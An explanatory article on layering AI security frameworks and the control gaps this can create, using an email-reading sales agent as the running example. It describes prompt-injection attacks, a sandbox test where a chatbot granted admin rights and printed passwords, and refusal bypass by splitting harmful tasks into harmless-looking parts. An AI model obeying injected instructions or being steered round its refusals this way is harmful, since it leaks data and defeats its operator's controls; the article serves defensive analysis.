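# Control gaps that appear when several AI security frameworks are layered together

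## The main AI security frameworks and why organisations combine them

An AI security framework is a published document that helps an organisation decide which risks to an AI system to address, and how. Standards bodies, government agencies, non-profit groups and technology companies all issue them. Some frameworks list attacks, while others set out management duties, divide an AI system into technical layers, or list protective measures. Each covers only part of AI security, so companies usually adopt several at once. It is an open question whether such a combination still leaves some risks unaddressed.

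In security, a control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits a risk, such as a password rule or a log that someone reads every morning. A control gap is a risk for which no suitable control is working, even if one is documented. For instance, a company may have a written rule that an employee reviews everything its AI system does, but still have a control gap because the reviewer left and nobody took over.

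### An agent that reads email

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a US government guide, defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on its own towards a set goal, typically a generative model plus software that gives it tools. For example, a company's sales team might use an agent that reads staff email. When a customer writes that she has moved, the agent finds her entry in the customer database and changes the address. The company rents the mail system and the database from other firms, which run them. Each of those firms also operates a tool server, a program through which the agent does its work.

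The agent reaches these servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A server first sends a list of its tools, giving each one's name, required inputs and a description in ordinary language. This list goes into the model's context, the text the model works from. The model picks a tool and writes a request, which the software around the model passes to the server. The server does the job and returns a result, which is also added to the context. The context now holds the company's own instructions, text from two outside firms, and emails, which anyone who knows a staff address can send.

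Prompt injection takes advantage of this mixture. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. A language model receives its whole context as one run of text and has no dependable way to tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's instructions in an email. If the email tells the agent to send out the customer list and the model complies, the agent will use its real access to do so. Each additional MCP server adds text that the model reads without any trust boundary, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by the security vendor Invicti.

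In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tried attacks of this sort on a chatbot that ran on the small open model Llama-3-8b and took customer emails into its context. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. In one attack, they scattered commands through an ordinary-looking complaint about an order. The chatbot replied that it had made the sender an administrator and printed a list of users with their passwords (all invented, since this was a sandbox). Overall, 80% of attacks succeeded at first, but only 15% did after they stripped markup from incoming text and put tags around each email to mark it as data. One small model in one sandbox is weak evidence about current products. The remaining 15% is probably the more useful figure, because it shows that some attacks still got through despite the large improvement.

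### Threat catalogues

A threat catalogue is a list of attacks or weaknesses that shows what can go wrong. Its users include developers, security engineers and red teams, which test their own organisation's systems by attacking them.

The most familiar ones come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its list for language-model applications, the *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, on 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* gives the ten in order:

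1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or freedom than the job needs
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption, meaning runaway use that runs up costs or blocks the service
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure, meaning leaks of the instructions and tool descriptions that developers meant to keep from users
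9. vector and embedding weaknesses, meaning faults in the indexes from which a model fetches documents
10. improper output handling

For this edition, OWASP drew on hundreds of experts and on research into thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranks first, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it heavily, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried it. The top ranking therefore rests mostly on professional judgement.

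OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors. Its entries include goal hijacking, misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and "rogue agents", which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes as compromised agents that act against their original purpose. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also shows entries for insecure communication between agents and the exploitation of people's trust in them, which would have little place in a list for language models.

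MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains a much larger catalogue, ATLAS. It sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given step) and technique (how). CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in release 2026.05, or about 170 with sub-techniques. Two of the tactics are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on. In August 2026 EC-Council, a certification body, also counted 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so these figures go out of date quickly.

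The third catalogue is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It is a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems and the defences against them. NIST (2026) released a new draft on 9 November 2026, with a focus on agents. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where NIST's older documents use "AI". It classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST intends it mainly as a common vocabulary for other standards. Comments are open until 18 December, so the latest final edition is still the one by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025).

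The two OWASP lists contain at least four names for a single hostile email to the sales agent: prompt injection, excessive agency, goal hijacking and tool misuse. OWASP sensibly recommends that designers assume an injection will eventually succeed, and limit the tools and permissions that a deceived model can reach. But OWASP and MITRE don't say who in an organisation should do this work, such as whether the sales or IT department should remove the agent's permission to export customer lists, and who should check next year that it is still gone.

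### Function frameworks

Function frameworks cover those matters. They organise the work by management activity over a system's life, and their main users are risk managers, compliance staff, executives and auditors.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary and has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. Map covers what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding which risks to treat first and treating them. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz still cite that version in 2026.

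Its 72 sub-points are deliberately general. One, under Govern, calls for clear, documented roles and lines of communication for AI risk. Another, under Measure, calls for the system's security and resilience to be evaluated and the results documented. This second point doesn't specify which attacks an evaluation should include, so a company could follow it fully without ever testing its agent with a hostile email. NIST added some of this detail in July 2024 in a companion profile for generative AI, which discusses prompt injection, but only as one item under one of twelve broad risks.

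ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, goes further in that a company can be certified against it. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews a company uses to run its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any that it leaves out. An outside auditor checks that the management system exists and operates, but does not certify that a particular agent withstands a particular attack. The standard also contains no catalogue of attacks to test an agent against.

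### Layered architectures

System architects and threat modellers, who work out how an attacker might get in, need to know where in a system a threat arises. A layered architecture divides the system into technical layers and assigns threats or controls to each.

MAESTRO, which the security researcher Ken Huang introduced through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025, has seven. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe them from the bottom up, and the parts of the sales agent fit in roughly as follows:

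| MAESTRO layer | In the sales agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model |
| 2. Data operations | Emails and customer records |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that plans steps and calls tools |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines and cloud services it runs on |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and alerts |
| 6. Security and compliance | Login and access rules |
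| 7. Agent ecosystem | The other firms' tool servers |

The last row is arguable because the tool servers could also go in layer 3. Zambare and colleagues had similar trouble. They built an agent that monitors a network, assigned its parts to the seven layers, and attacked it by replaying traffic and tampering with the log file that served as its memory. Both attacks measurably slowed the agent. In their threat table, however, they sort the attacks under different headings, such as perception, memory, reasoning and action, and a reader cannot trace every threat back to one of the seven layers.

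Google released its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 and added guidance on agents in version 2.0, in October 2025. SAIF's risk map splits a system into data, infrastructure, model and application, and links risks and controls to each part. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz object that SAIF is tied to one vendor's infrastructure. This objection is somewhat weaker now that Google has given the risk map's data to an industry coalition.

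Both frameworks leave out most of the management side by design. A diagram of layers includes no deadlines or budgets, and a company cannot be certified against MAESTRO.

### General control lists

The oldest kind of framework predates the current AI boom. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 lists more than a thousand security and privacy controls and refinements, in 20 families such as access control, incident response and supply chain risk. Revision 5 came out in September 2020, and its latest widely used minor update, release 5.2.0, came out in August 2025. US federal agencies must select their controls from it. Many contractors and private companies use it too, because each control is specific enough for an auditor to check.

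Control AC-6, least privilege, restricts users, and processes that act for them, to the access their tasks require. The sales agent is such a process, so the company should withdraw its right to export the whole customer database. But AC-6 does not address the risk that an email could redirect the agent to misuse access it legitimately has, for instance by changing one customer's address to the attacker's. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that most current controls are designed for systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or supervised by a person, whereas agents run continuously and keep long-term memories. NIST has begun to write AI "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, and the Cloud Security Alliance has published a separate AI Controls Matrix.

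### Why organisations combine them

A security engineer at the example company who had only the OWASP lists would know that a hostile email can take over the agent, but she would have no agreed procedure for making the sales department give up any of the agent's permissions. A compliance officer who had only the AI RMF would have a register of roles and a duty to evaluate security, but no list of attacks to evaluate against. With MAESTRO they could agree on where to put a defence, and SP 800-53 would give them wording that an auditor can test. Organisations usually combine the four for these reasons.

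Organisations also combine frameworks because outside parties require them. A customer may insist on an ISO certificate, while a government contract requires SP 800-53. Regulators add their own documents. OCC (2026), from the office that supervises national banks in the United States, gives bank examiners a 16-component AI framework that includes data governance, internal audit and vendor risk. Examiners would use that document when assessing a bank that ran the email agent, whatever other frameworks the bank had adopted.

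The publishers also expect readers to combine frameworks. SC Media reports that OWASP mapped its 2026 risks to nine outside frameworks. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a separate crosswalk, a table that links the items of one framework to those of another. NIST, NSA and CISA refer to NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework in their guide on AI incidents instead of starting from scratch.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct review of the catalogues' limits. Chang and colleagues rated ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy and the OWASP lists on seven dimensions, including coverage of the whole life cycle, of supply chains, and of agents that use tools or work together. They gave each of the three a full "yes" on only one dimension (AI security for ATLAS and OWASP, life cycle for NIST) and gave Cisco's own framework a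 full "yes" on all seven.

Cisco sells AI security products, and the dimensions closely follow its framework's design principles, so the perfect score means little. Some of the other ratings are also out of date. Chang and colleagues gave ATLAS a "no" for agents and tools in December 2025, but by May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter had reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project that had expanded its coverage of agents. The general finding that each catalogue covers only part of the field is more reliable, because it does not depend on Cisco's scoring. Chang and colleagues point out that NIST describes the terms in its own taxonomy as not exhaustive.

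Cisco instead offers a single integrated framework, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 sub-techniques and 25 categories of harmful content. It includes advice on testing and monitoring, but it is structured mostly as a larger threat catalogue. If the example company adopted it in place of the OWASP lists, the company would still need another document to help it decide who revokes the agent's permissions.

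## How gaps can arise between sound frameworks

Suppose the company with the email agent already uses the OWASP lists and now adopts MAESTRO too. The OWASP lists haven't changed, so every risk that had guidance before still has it. Paper coverage is the share of risks on a given list for which at least one adopted framework offers relevant guidance. Adding a framework can never lower it. This is the strongest objection to the idea that layering creates gaps, and it is correct about paper coverage.

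However, guidance reduces a risk only if someone acts on it. Operating coverage is the share of the same risks that have a working control with an owner, and it can fall while paper coverage rises. For example, an engineer at the company might check the agent's permissions every month. When the company adopts ISO/IEC 42001 and sets up a compliance team, she might reasonably think that checking permissions is now the team's job, and stop. If the team assumes that she still does it, nobody checks them.

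### Five types of gap

An omission gap is a risk that none of the adopted frameworks covers. Suppose one of the outside firms rewrites a tool's description after the company has approved the tool, and the new text leads the agent to copy customer records to an unfamiliar address. If no adopted framework covers changes to approved tools, the company has an omission gap. The gap existed before the company combined the frameworks, and adding another framework might close it.

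Combining frameworks can create or hide four other types of gap. A mapping gap is a risk that a company treats as covered because a crosswalk links two items that are not equivalent. For example, a crosswalk might link OWASP's entry on prompt injection to AC-6, the least-privilege control in SP 800-53. The company then trims the agent's permissions and marks prompt injection as covered, although an attacker can still use a hostile email to misuse the remaining permissions. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that most crosswalks match controls but neglect deeper differences between the documents, such as how each defines risk, so a mapping can fail without anyone noticing.

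A boundary gap is a risk created by the interaction of layers or stages that each look secure alone. For example, a database may release only records that an agent is authorized to read, and a mail system may accept messages only from logged-in accounts. If the agent follows instructions in a hostile email, it can read a record from the database and mail it to a stranger, even though both systems are working properly.

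An ownership gap is a risk that each party or team assumes another is handling. The company may expect its mail provider to filter out hostile emails, while the provider looks only for spam and viruses and expects its customers to protect their own agents. Ownership gaps can also arise inside one company. According to Dhiman, security and compliance teams may take on ISO/IEC 42001, risk and engineering teams the AI RMF, and lawyers the EU's AI Act, with each group keeping its own list of AI systems and its own risk register. Dhiman takes this pattern from earlier analyses, many by practitioners, so it is a plausible description rather than a measured finding.

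A version gap is a risk that a company misses because one framework has changed and the documents mapped to it have not. NIST's attack taxonomy could soon produce one. The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is numbered AI 100-2. The November 2026 draft is numbered SP 2400-102 and adds a separate index of attacks on agents. If NIST finalises the draft in this form, a risk register built from the 2025 edition will have no rows for attacks that first appear in the new index.

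Only mapping gaps and version gaps have to involve more than one document. A company with a single framework, or none, can still have boundary and ownership gaps. Combining frameworks makes these gaps more likely when it spreads the work over more teams. It can also hide them, because a spreadsheet with an entry in every row looks complete.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a company adopts n frameworks, which cover shares c₁, c₂, …, cₙ of a list of risks. The share U that at least one of them covers has to lie within these limits:

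max(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ U ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ)

Take an invented case in which three frameworks cover 60, 55 and 50 of 100 risks. If the two smaller frameworks only repeat what is in the largest, the union is 60. If they overlap as little as possible, it is all 100, since the three numbers add up to more than that. Independence gives a figure in between. It means that knowing whether one framework covers a risk gives no clue about whether another does. The three frameworks miss 40%, 45% and 50% of the risks, so the share that all of them miss is the product of these:

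U = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ) = 1 − 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.91

Paper coverage is then 91 risks out of 100. The company still has to turn the guidance into specific controls, find owners for them and keep them working:

| Step | Invented rate | Risks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| At least one framework offers guidance | | 91 |
| The company has a specific control | 85% of these | 77 |
| The control has an owner | 80% of these | 62 |
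| The control works | 90% of these | 56 |

Operating coverage is therefore about 56. Real rates could be much better or worse, but the example helps in comparing ways to improve. A fourth framework that independently covered half the list would raise paper coverage from 91 to 95.5, but operating coverage only from 56 to 58. Finding owners for 90% of the controls instead of 80% would raise operating coverage to 63 without a new framework. If the extra paperwork from the fourth framework cut the share of controls with owners from 80% to 76%, operating coverage would be very slightly lower than before the framework was added.

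The figure of 91 is probably too high as well, because real frameworks tend to cover the same risks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the mathematics for a similar problem, that of two intrusion detectors on one network. Let θA(x) and θB(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B miss a particular attack x, and let QA and QB be their averages over all attacks, weighted by how likely each attack is. Then:

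P(both miss the next attack) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks and zero if their misses are independent.

The same reasoning applies to frameworks. Suppose that 50 of the 100 risks are famous and 50 are obscure. The three frameworks cover 90%, 80% and 80% of the famous risks, but only 30%, 30% and 20% of the obscure ones. Their totals are still 60, 55 and 50. Even if the frameworks are independent within each group, together they cover nearly all the famous risks but only about 30 of the obscure ones. Their combined coverage drops from 91 risks to 80, and operating coverage, at the same rates as before, drops to 49.

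Something like this is likely in practice, because people who write frameworks read the same research, learn from the same publicised attacks and borrow from one another. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written versions of a program had quite strongly correlated failures, although engineers had hoped they would fail independently.

*UGAF-ITS* (2026), a harmonisation framework for AI in transport systems, shows roughly how much management documents repeat each other. It reduces the 154 obligations in the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF to 12 controls, each of which draws on all three documents. The 53 obligations that concern risk management are reduced to two controls. The reduction is only a rough measure of overlap, because wording the controls more broadly would make it larger, and it covers management duties rather than attacks. Even so, this much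 repetition suggests that the documents are not independent.

### Why securing each part need not secure the whole

These calculations treat each risk as a separate item to check off, but boundary gaps exist only when the parts of a system work together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example. One component has capability u₁ and another has capability u₂. Neither can reach a forbidden capability, f, alone, so both pass a safety check, but anything that has both u₁ and u₂ can reach it. For the email agent, u₁ could be reading customer records, u₂ could be sending mail to outside addresses, and f would be leaking the records. Improving either component doesn't help as long as it keeps its capability.

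Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. To see how common the underlying structure is, Spera examined 900 runs from public benchmarks of AI tool use and found that 42.6% included a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Such steps can be harmless, as when a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. Spera also shows that a computer can quickly work out everything a combined system can reach if someone has written down all the rules for how capabilities combine. Writing down those rules is probably the hard part for a company that rents its tools from other firms.

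Experiments with language models have produced the same effect. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes work by Kothamasu and colleagues, who split harmful tasks into subtasks that each looked harmless and gave each subtask to a separate session. The models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the complete tasks, but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones.

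Computer scientists met the problem much earlier, in systems that hold secrets. Roughly speaking, such a system has non-interference if nothing done by users with access to the secrets affects what ordinary users see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied what happens to this property when systems are connected. Franco and Gershenson summarise McCullough's result as showing that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one.

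Later work clarified when this happens. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that non-interference still holds if the connected systems have no feedback, meaning that no system's output returns to it through another. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, examined a family of secrecy properties and found that several still hold when one system passes its output to the next in a chain, but fewer do when the output can loop back. The email agent has such a loop at every step, because the result of each tool call enters its context and influences its next request.

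Designers can avoid the problem even with feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) described a property called restrictiveness and showed that connecting restrictive systems produces a restrictive whole. McLean proposed a simpler alternative, separability, which keeps secret and ordinary activity apart and also still holds with feedback. Zakinthinos and Lee found a way to connect systems that preserves non-interference despite feedback loops. Secure parts can therefore make a secure whole, but only if the designers choose a property that still holds after the parts are connected and check that every part has it.

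All of these results are about systems rather than documents such as frameworks, but they matter for a combined set of frameworks if a company checks one layer at a time. For instance, it might test the model against the OWASP lists and the login system against SP 800-53, then conclude that the agent is secure because both passed, which doesn't follow. The problem is much smaller if the company also runs an end-to-end test, in which a tester sends a hostile email to the working agent and checks what information leaves the company. Using several frameworks doesn't prevent such a test, and some of them may prompt the company to run one.

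### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

Even a large set of frameworks may not close every gap. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to NIST, the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails (the policies, filters and other measures that keep an AI system within its operator's rules) is robust against all hostile prompts. NIST concluded that organisations should stop treating AI security as "one and done" and instead monitor and update their systems continuously.

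Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. He starts with an ideal AI system that has unlimited computing power and accepts prompts of any length. The proof then has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
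2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have a length of n or less, and each of them prints at most one prompt. So there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no program this short can print.
3. Suppose that a guardrail could verify this fact about one of those prompts. A simple program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it.
4. The search program contains little besides the number n, so for large n it is much shorter than n. It would be a short program that prints a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

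It follows that there are truths about forbidden prompts that no guardrail can verify. A second theorem extends this to real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but Vassilev points out that Earth lacks the resources to test them all. He also assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than possible hostile prompts.

The theorem is narrower than NIST's summary of it. It shows that no guardrail can verify a certain truth about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing that truth. The theorem would hold even for a filter that stopped all attacks by rejecting every prompt. The conclusion that some attack will always get through also depends on Vassilev's informal argument that human language is too ambiguous for a finite set of rules to catch every way of hiding a harmful request. This seems right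 for any usable system. Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate, which is probably better evidence for NIST's advice than the theorem is.

Franco and Gershenson derive a related limit for agents more directly. They imagine an agent that runs some ordinary program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm requires predicting whether the ordinary program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, the prediction is possible in principle but generally takes too much computation to be practical.

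Neither result depends on how many frameworks a company uses. Vassilev counts measures at every level as guardrails, from the cleaning of training data to the protection of cloud infrastructure, and links them to the four functions of the AI RMF. If a company merges the rules from five frameworks, the longer list is still finite, so the same limit applies to it as to each original. The proof gives reason to expect that some attacks will get past any set of frameworks, but it is not evidence that combining frameworks creates gaps.

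NIST's Vassilev recommends that companies have red teams constantly look for new attacks before criminals find them, continuously update their guardrails, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. A company that follows this advice will change its guardrails often, and each change could open a version gap unless someone also updates the documents that refer to the guardrails.

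### Why layering still helps

Security engineers have long combined imperfect defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses, which is usually called defence in depth. Littlewood and Strigini's formula supports this practice, since two defences together never miss more than the better one misses alone, even if their failures are strongly correlated.

For example, the defences that Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz added to their chatbot still let 15% of attacks through. Suppose the company uses similar defences and has an employee approve every change of address, and that she would miss 10% of the hostile changes. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 1.5% of attacks get past both, but this rises to 10% in the worst case, where the defences let through every attack she would miss.

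The figure could even be lower than 1.5% if each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity". Odd formatting that confuses a filter probably won't fool the employee, while the filter works just as well late on a Friday, when the employee may be less attentive. Frameworks can complement each other in the same way, as a threat catalogue and a function framework do.

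Littlewood and Strigini mention false alarms, the expense of ownership and slower systems as drawbacks of extra layers. More protection can also backfire. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways this might happen: a single fault could defeat several protections at once, guards could leave the work to each other, and people who felt safer could take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simplified security force and found support for two of the three, including the single shared fault. The comparison with frameworks is only an analogy, but a team that assumes another framework covers a risk is behaving much like a guard who leaves the work to a colleague.

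Layering also adds general controls, which can stop attacks that no catalogue has named, so an omission gap is not always a control gap. For example, if the company has withdrawn the agent's right to export the customer list, a new type of attack can't use that right either. In the invented case above, such controls might stop some of the nine risks for which no framework offers guidance, so coverage on paper can understate a company's protection as well as overstate it.

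*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, makes a broader case for such controls. The researchers recommend that engineers treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. They explain how established principles of systems security could have prevented eleven real attacks on agents. An attack is easier to stop in hindsight, but these principles don't require anyone to have predicted the exact attack. The researchers accept that unsolved problems still make the principles difficult to apply to agents.

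Frameworks written from different viewpoints can also expose each other's omissions. *UGAF-ITS* notes that the EU AI Act goes into more detail than ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF about how people should be able to intervene in an AI system. A company that had adopted only the two voluntary documents could discover this by comparing them with the Act, and might then give its staff a way to stop the email agent mid-task. Similarly, an engineer working through MAESTRO's seven layers might come to the outside firms' tool servers and realise that her tests against the OWASP lists had never included them.

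## What crosswalk documents show and what they hide

Comparing frameworks clause by clause takes a long time, so many companies start from a crosswalk that someone else has made. In *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks*, Lethaby describes a bank analyst who spends two weeks matching one payment-card standard to the bank's existing controls. He adds that thousands of organisations build the same tables separately and get slightly different results. A ready-made crosswalk saves much of this work, but whether a company can rely on it depends on what the table records about each link, and many tables record very little.

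### How a crosswalk is made

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for linking other documents to its own. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of items it will link, in which direction, and how complete it will be. The mapper then chooses a style of relationship, judges a sample of pairs, and has other experts review those judgments before working through the rest, noting a reason for each link.

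The simplest style, which NIST calls a "concept crosswalk", records only that two items are related. For example, a table might link one standard's identity governance control to AC-2, the account management control in SP 800-53. A reader can't tell whether the controls are equivalent, whether they merely overlap, or whether one is part of the other or has to come before it. Scarfone and colleagues consider the style useful for pointing readers to further reading, but readers still have to read both documents.

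A more informative style borrows five relations from set theory. The last column below follows from their definitions:

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | If a company has done all of B, has it done all of A? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | Yes |
| Subset | B contains everything in A, and more | Yes |
| Superset | A contains everything in B, and more | No |
| Intersects | Each has content that the other lacks | No |
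| None | They share no content | No |

The mapper also states whether the judgement rests on the items' wording, on their meaning, or on what happens when someone carries them out, and this choice can change the answer. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework contain nearly the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". Their wording only intersects, but their meaning is equal if both documents use those words for the same people.

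Even a careful mapping can later lose its record of how the paired controls relate. If someone copies only the pairs of codes into a company spreadsheet, for instance, that drops the relation column and leaves a plain crosswalk. Recovering the relations then requires judging the pairs again.

### When an overlap passes for a match

Another pair of items from the same NIST documents shows how this leads to a mapping gap. The Cybersecurity Framework item limits access to "physical and logical assets and associated facilities", while the Privacy Framework item limits access to "data and devices". NIST records that the two items intersect.

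Suppose the company with the email agent has implemented B, so only authorised staff can access its customer records and laptops. An employee sees that a crosswalk links B to A, takes the link to mean "equal", and marks A as done. But only A covers buildings, and nobody has checked who can walk into the office. The company has missed A \ B, the part of A outside B, even though the spreadsheet row is complete and cites a NIST document.

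Chains of links are riskier still. If A covers risks 1 and 2, B covers 2 and 3, and C covers 3 and 4, then A overlaps with B and B with C, but A and C have nothing in common. Scarfone and colleagues warn mappers not to assume that a relationship carries over across links. This matters because many crosswalks use SP 800-53 as a hub. Lethaby writes that AC-2 "simultaneously satisfies" particular requirements in an information security standard, a payment-card standard and an EU law on banks' digital resilience. The crosswalk he describes links AC-2 to those requirements, but a link alone doesn't establish that AC-2 satisfies any of them.

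### A matrix with no empty cells

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, is the broadest of the AI security crosswalks described here. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and frameworks from NIST and ISO. An earlier version, the *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, linked 41 vulnerabilities to 20 frameworks, although its documentation also gives the framework count as 17 and 23. The 41 vulnerabilities were the ten entries for language-model applications, the ten for agents, and 21 data security risks, such as leaks between users' conversations.

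The documentation for the earlier version includes a summary matrix of 20 frameworks against the three lists. All 60 cells contain a tick, and none has a grade. A tick can't mean coverage, because a company that adopted only the payment-card standard would then have guidance on all 41 vulnerabilities, including misinformation.

The ticks also stand for different relationships, so a tick is probably best read as meaning that a relevant file exists. Most mean that OWASP has linked the vulnerabilities to controls. For MAESTRO, OWASP says it linked each vulnerability to the technical layer where it starts, which helps an engineer find the problem but is not a control. The ATLAS file links vulnerabilities mainly to attack techniques.

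OWASP does provide those files, with notes on individual controls, and a careful user would go straight to them. On the page for its data security work, OWASP also acknowledges that traditional data security frameworks "no longer map cleanly to what needs protection", a difficulty that isn't apparent from the matrix.

One of the 60 ticks, AIUC-1's tick for OWASP's agent list, can be compared with a closer study of the same two documents. AIUC-1 is a standard against which companies can certify AI agents. In May 2026, OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) mapped the two documents to each other in both directions, added a gap analysis, and identified eight priority areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. They include agent identity, limits on what a running agent can do, proof of where components come from, and controls on the structure of data that agents and tools exchange.

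Several of these eight areas matter for the email agent, which acts through tools that outside firms supply. The areas are suggestions for improving a standard, so they don't prove that certified agents lack protection. A certified company may well have added its own controls, but anyone who relied on the tick would have had no reason to check for those controls.

### Grading the links

Open Security Architecture, an open-source project for security practitioners, grades its links instead of ticking them. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* estimates how far the controls in SP 800-53 meet each of 37 clauses in the AI management standard. The average is 53.0%:

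| Grade | Number of clauses | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 8 | 1–39% |
| Partial | 18 | 40–64% |
| Substantial | 11 | 65–84% |
| Full | 0 | 85% or more |

Under these grades, the coverage reported for the same documents depends heavily on how coverage is defined. All 37 clauses score above zero, so a tick-box crosswalk would report 100% coverage. The figure falls to 11 of 37, or 30%, if only substantial coverage counts, and to zero if only full coverage counts.

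Open Security Architecture finds a "major gap" in five clauses, which it describes as follows:

- A.7.2, the quality of training data
- A.7.3, where data came from and how it has changed
- A.7.4, the labelling of training data
- A.8.2, telling people that they are dealing with AI and how it reaches decisions
- A.9.3, letting users contest those decisions

The labelling clause is a good example of a weak link. SP 800-53's labelling controls concern security markings, such as "confidential" on a document or a disk, while the ISO clause, as the project describes it, concerns people who tag examples for a model to learn from. Lethaby says the project compares the aims of two items and does not match keywords, but here the items seem to have little in common beyond the word "labelling".

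Some low scores here have little to do with security. A company that never tells customers they are writing to an AI may be treating them badly, but an attacker gains nothing from it. The more worrying security gaps are in clauses with milder labels. Open Security Architecture notes that SP 800-53 lacks tests of a model's resistance to attack, specific protection against poisoned training data, and limits on how much an AI system may do before a person has to step in. Such limits could stop the email agent from changing a thousand addresses in one night, even if its account has permission to change each one.

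The scores are the project's own expert judgement, as Lethaby acknowledges, and the project advises users to have qualified assessors check them. They also need checking because the project counts 37 controls in the ISO/IEC 42001 annex, which lists 38, and several of its headings differ from the official ones. For example, the project's heading for A.7.4 is about labelling, but the published control covers data quality in general. The 53.0% is therefore a rating of the project's paraphrase, and could change if someone repeated the work with the official text. The written notes on each gap are more useful than the average.

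### Documents that answer different questions

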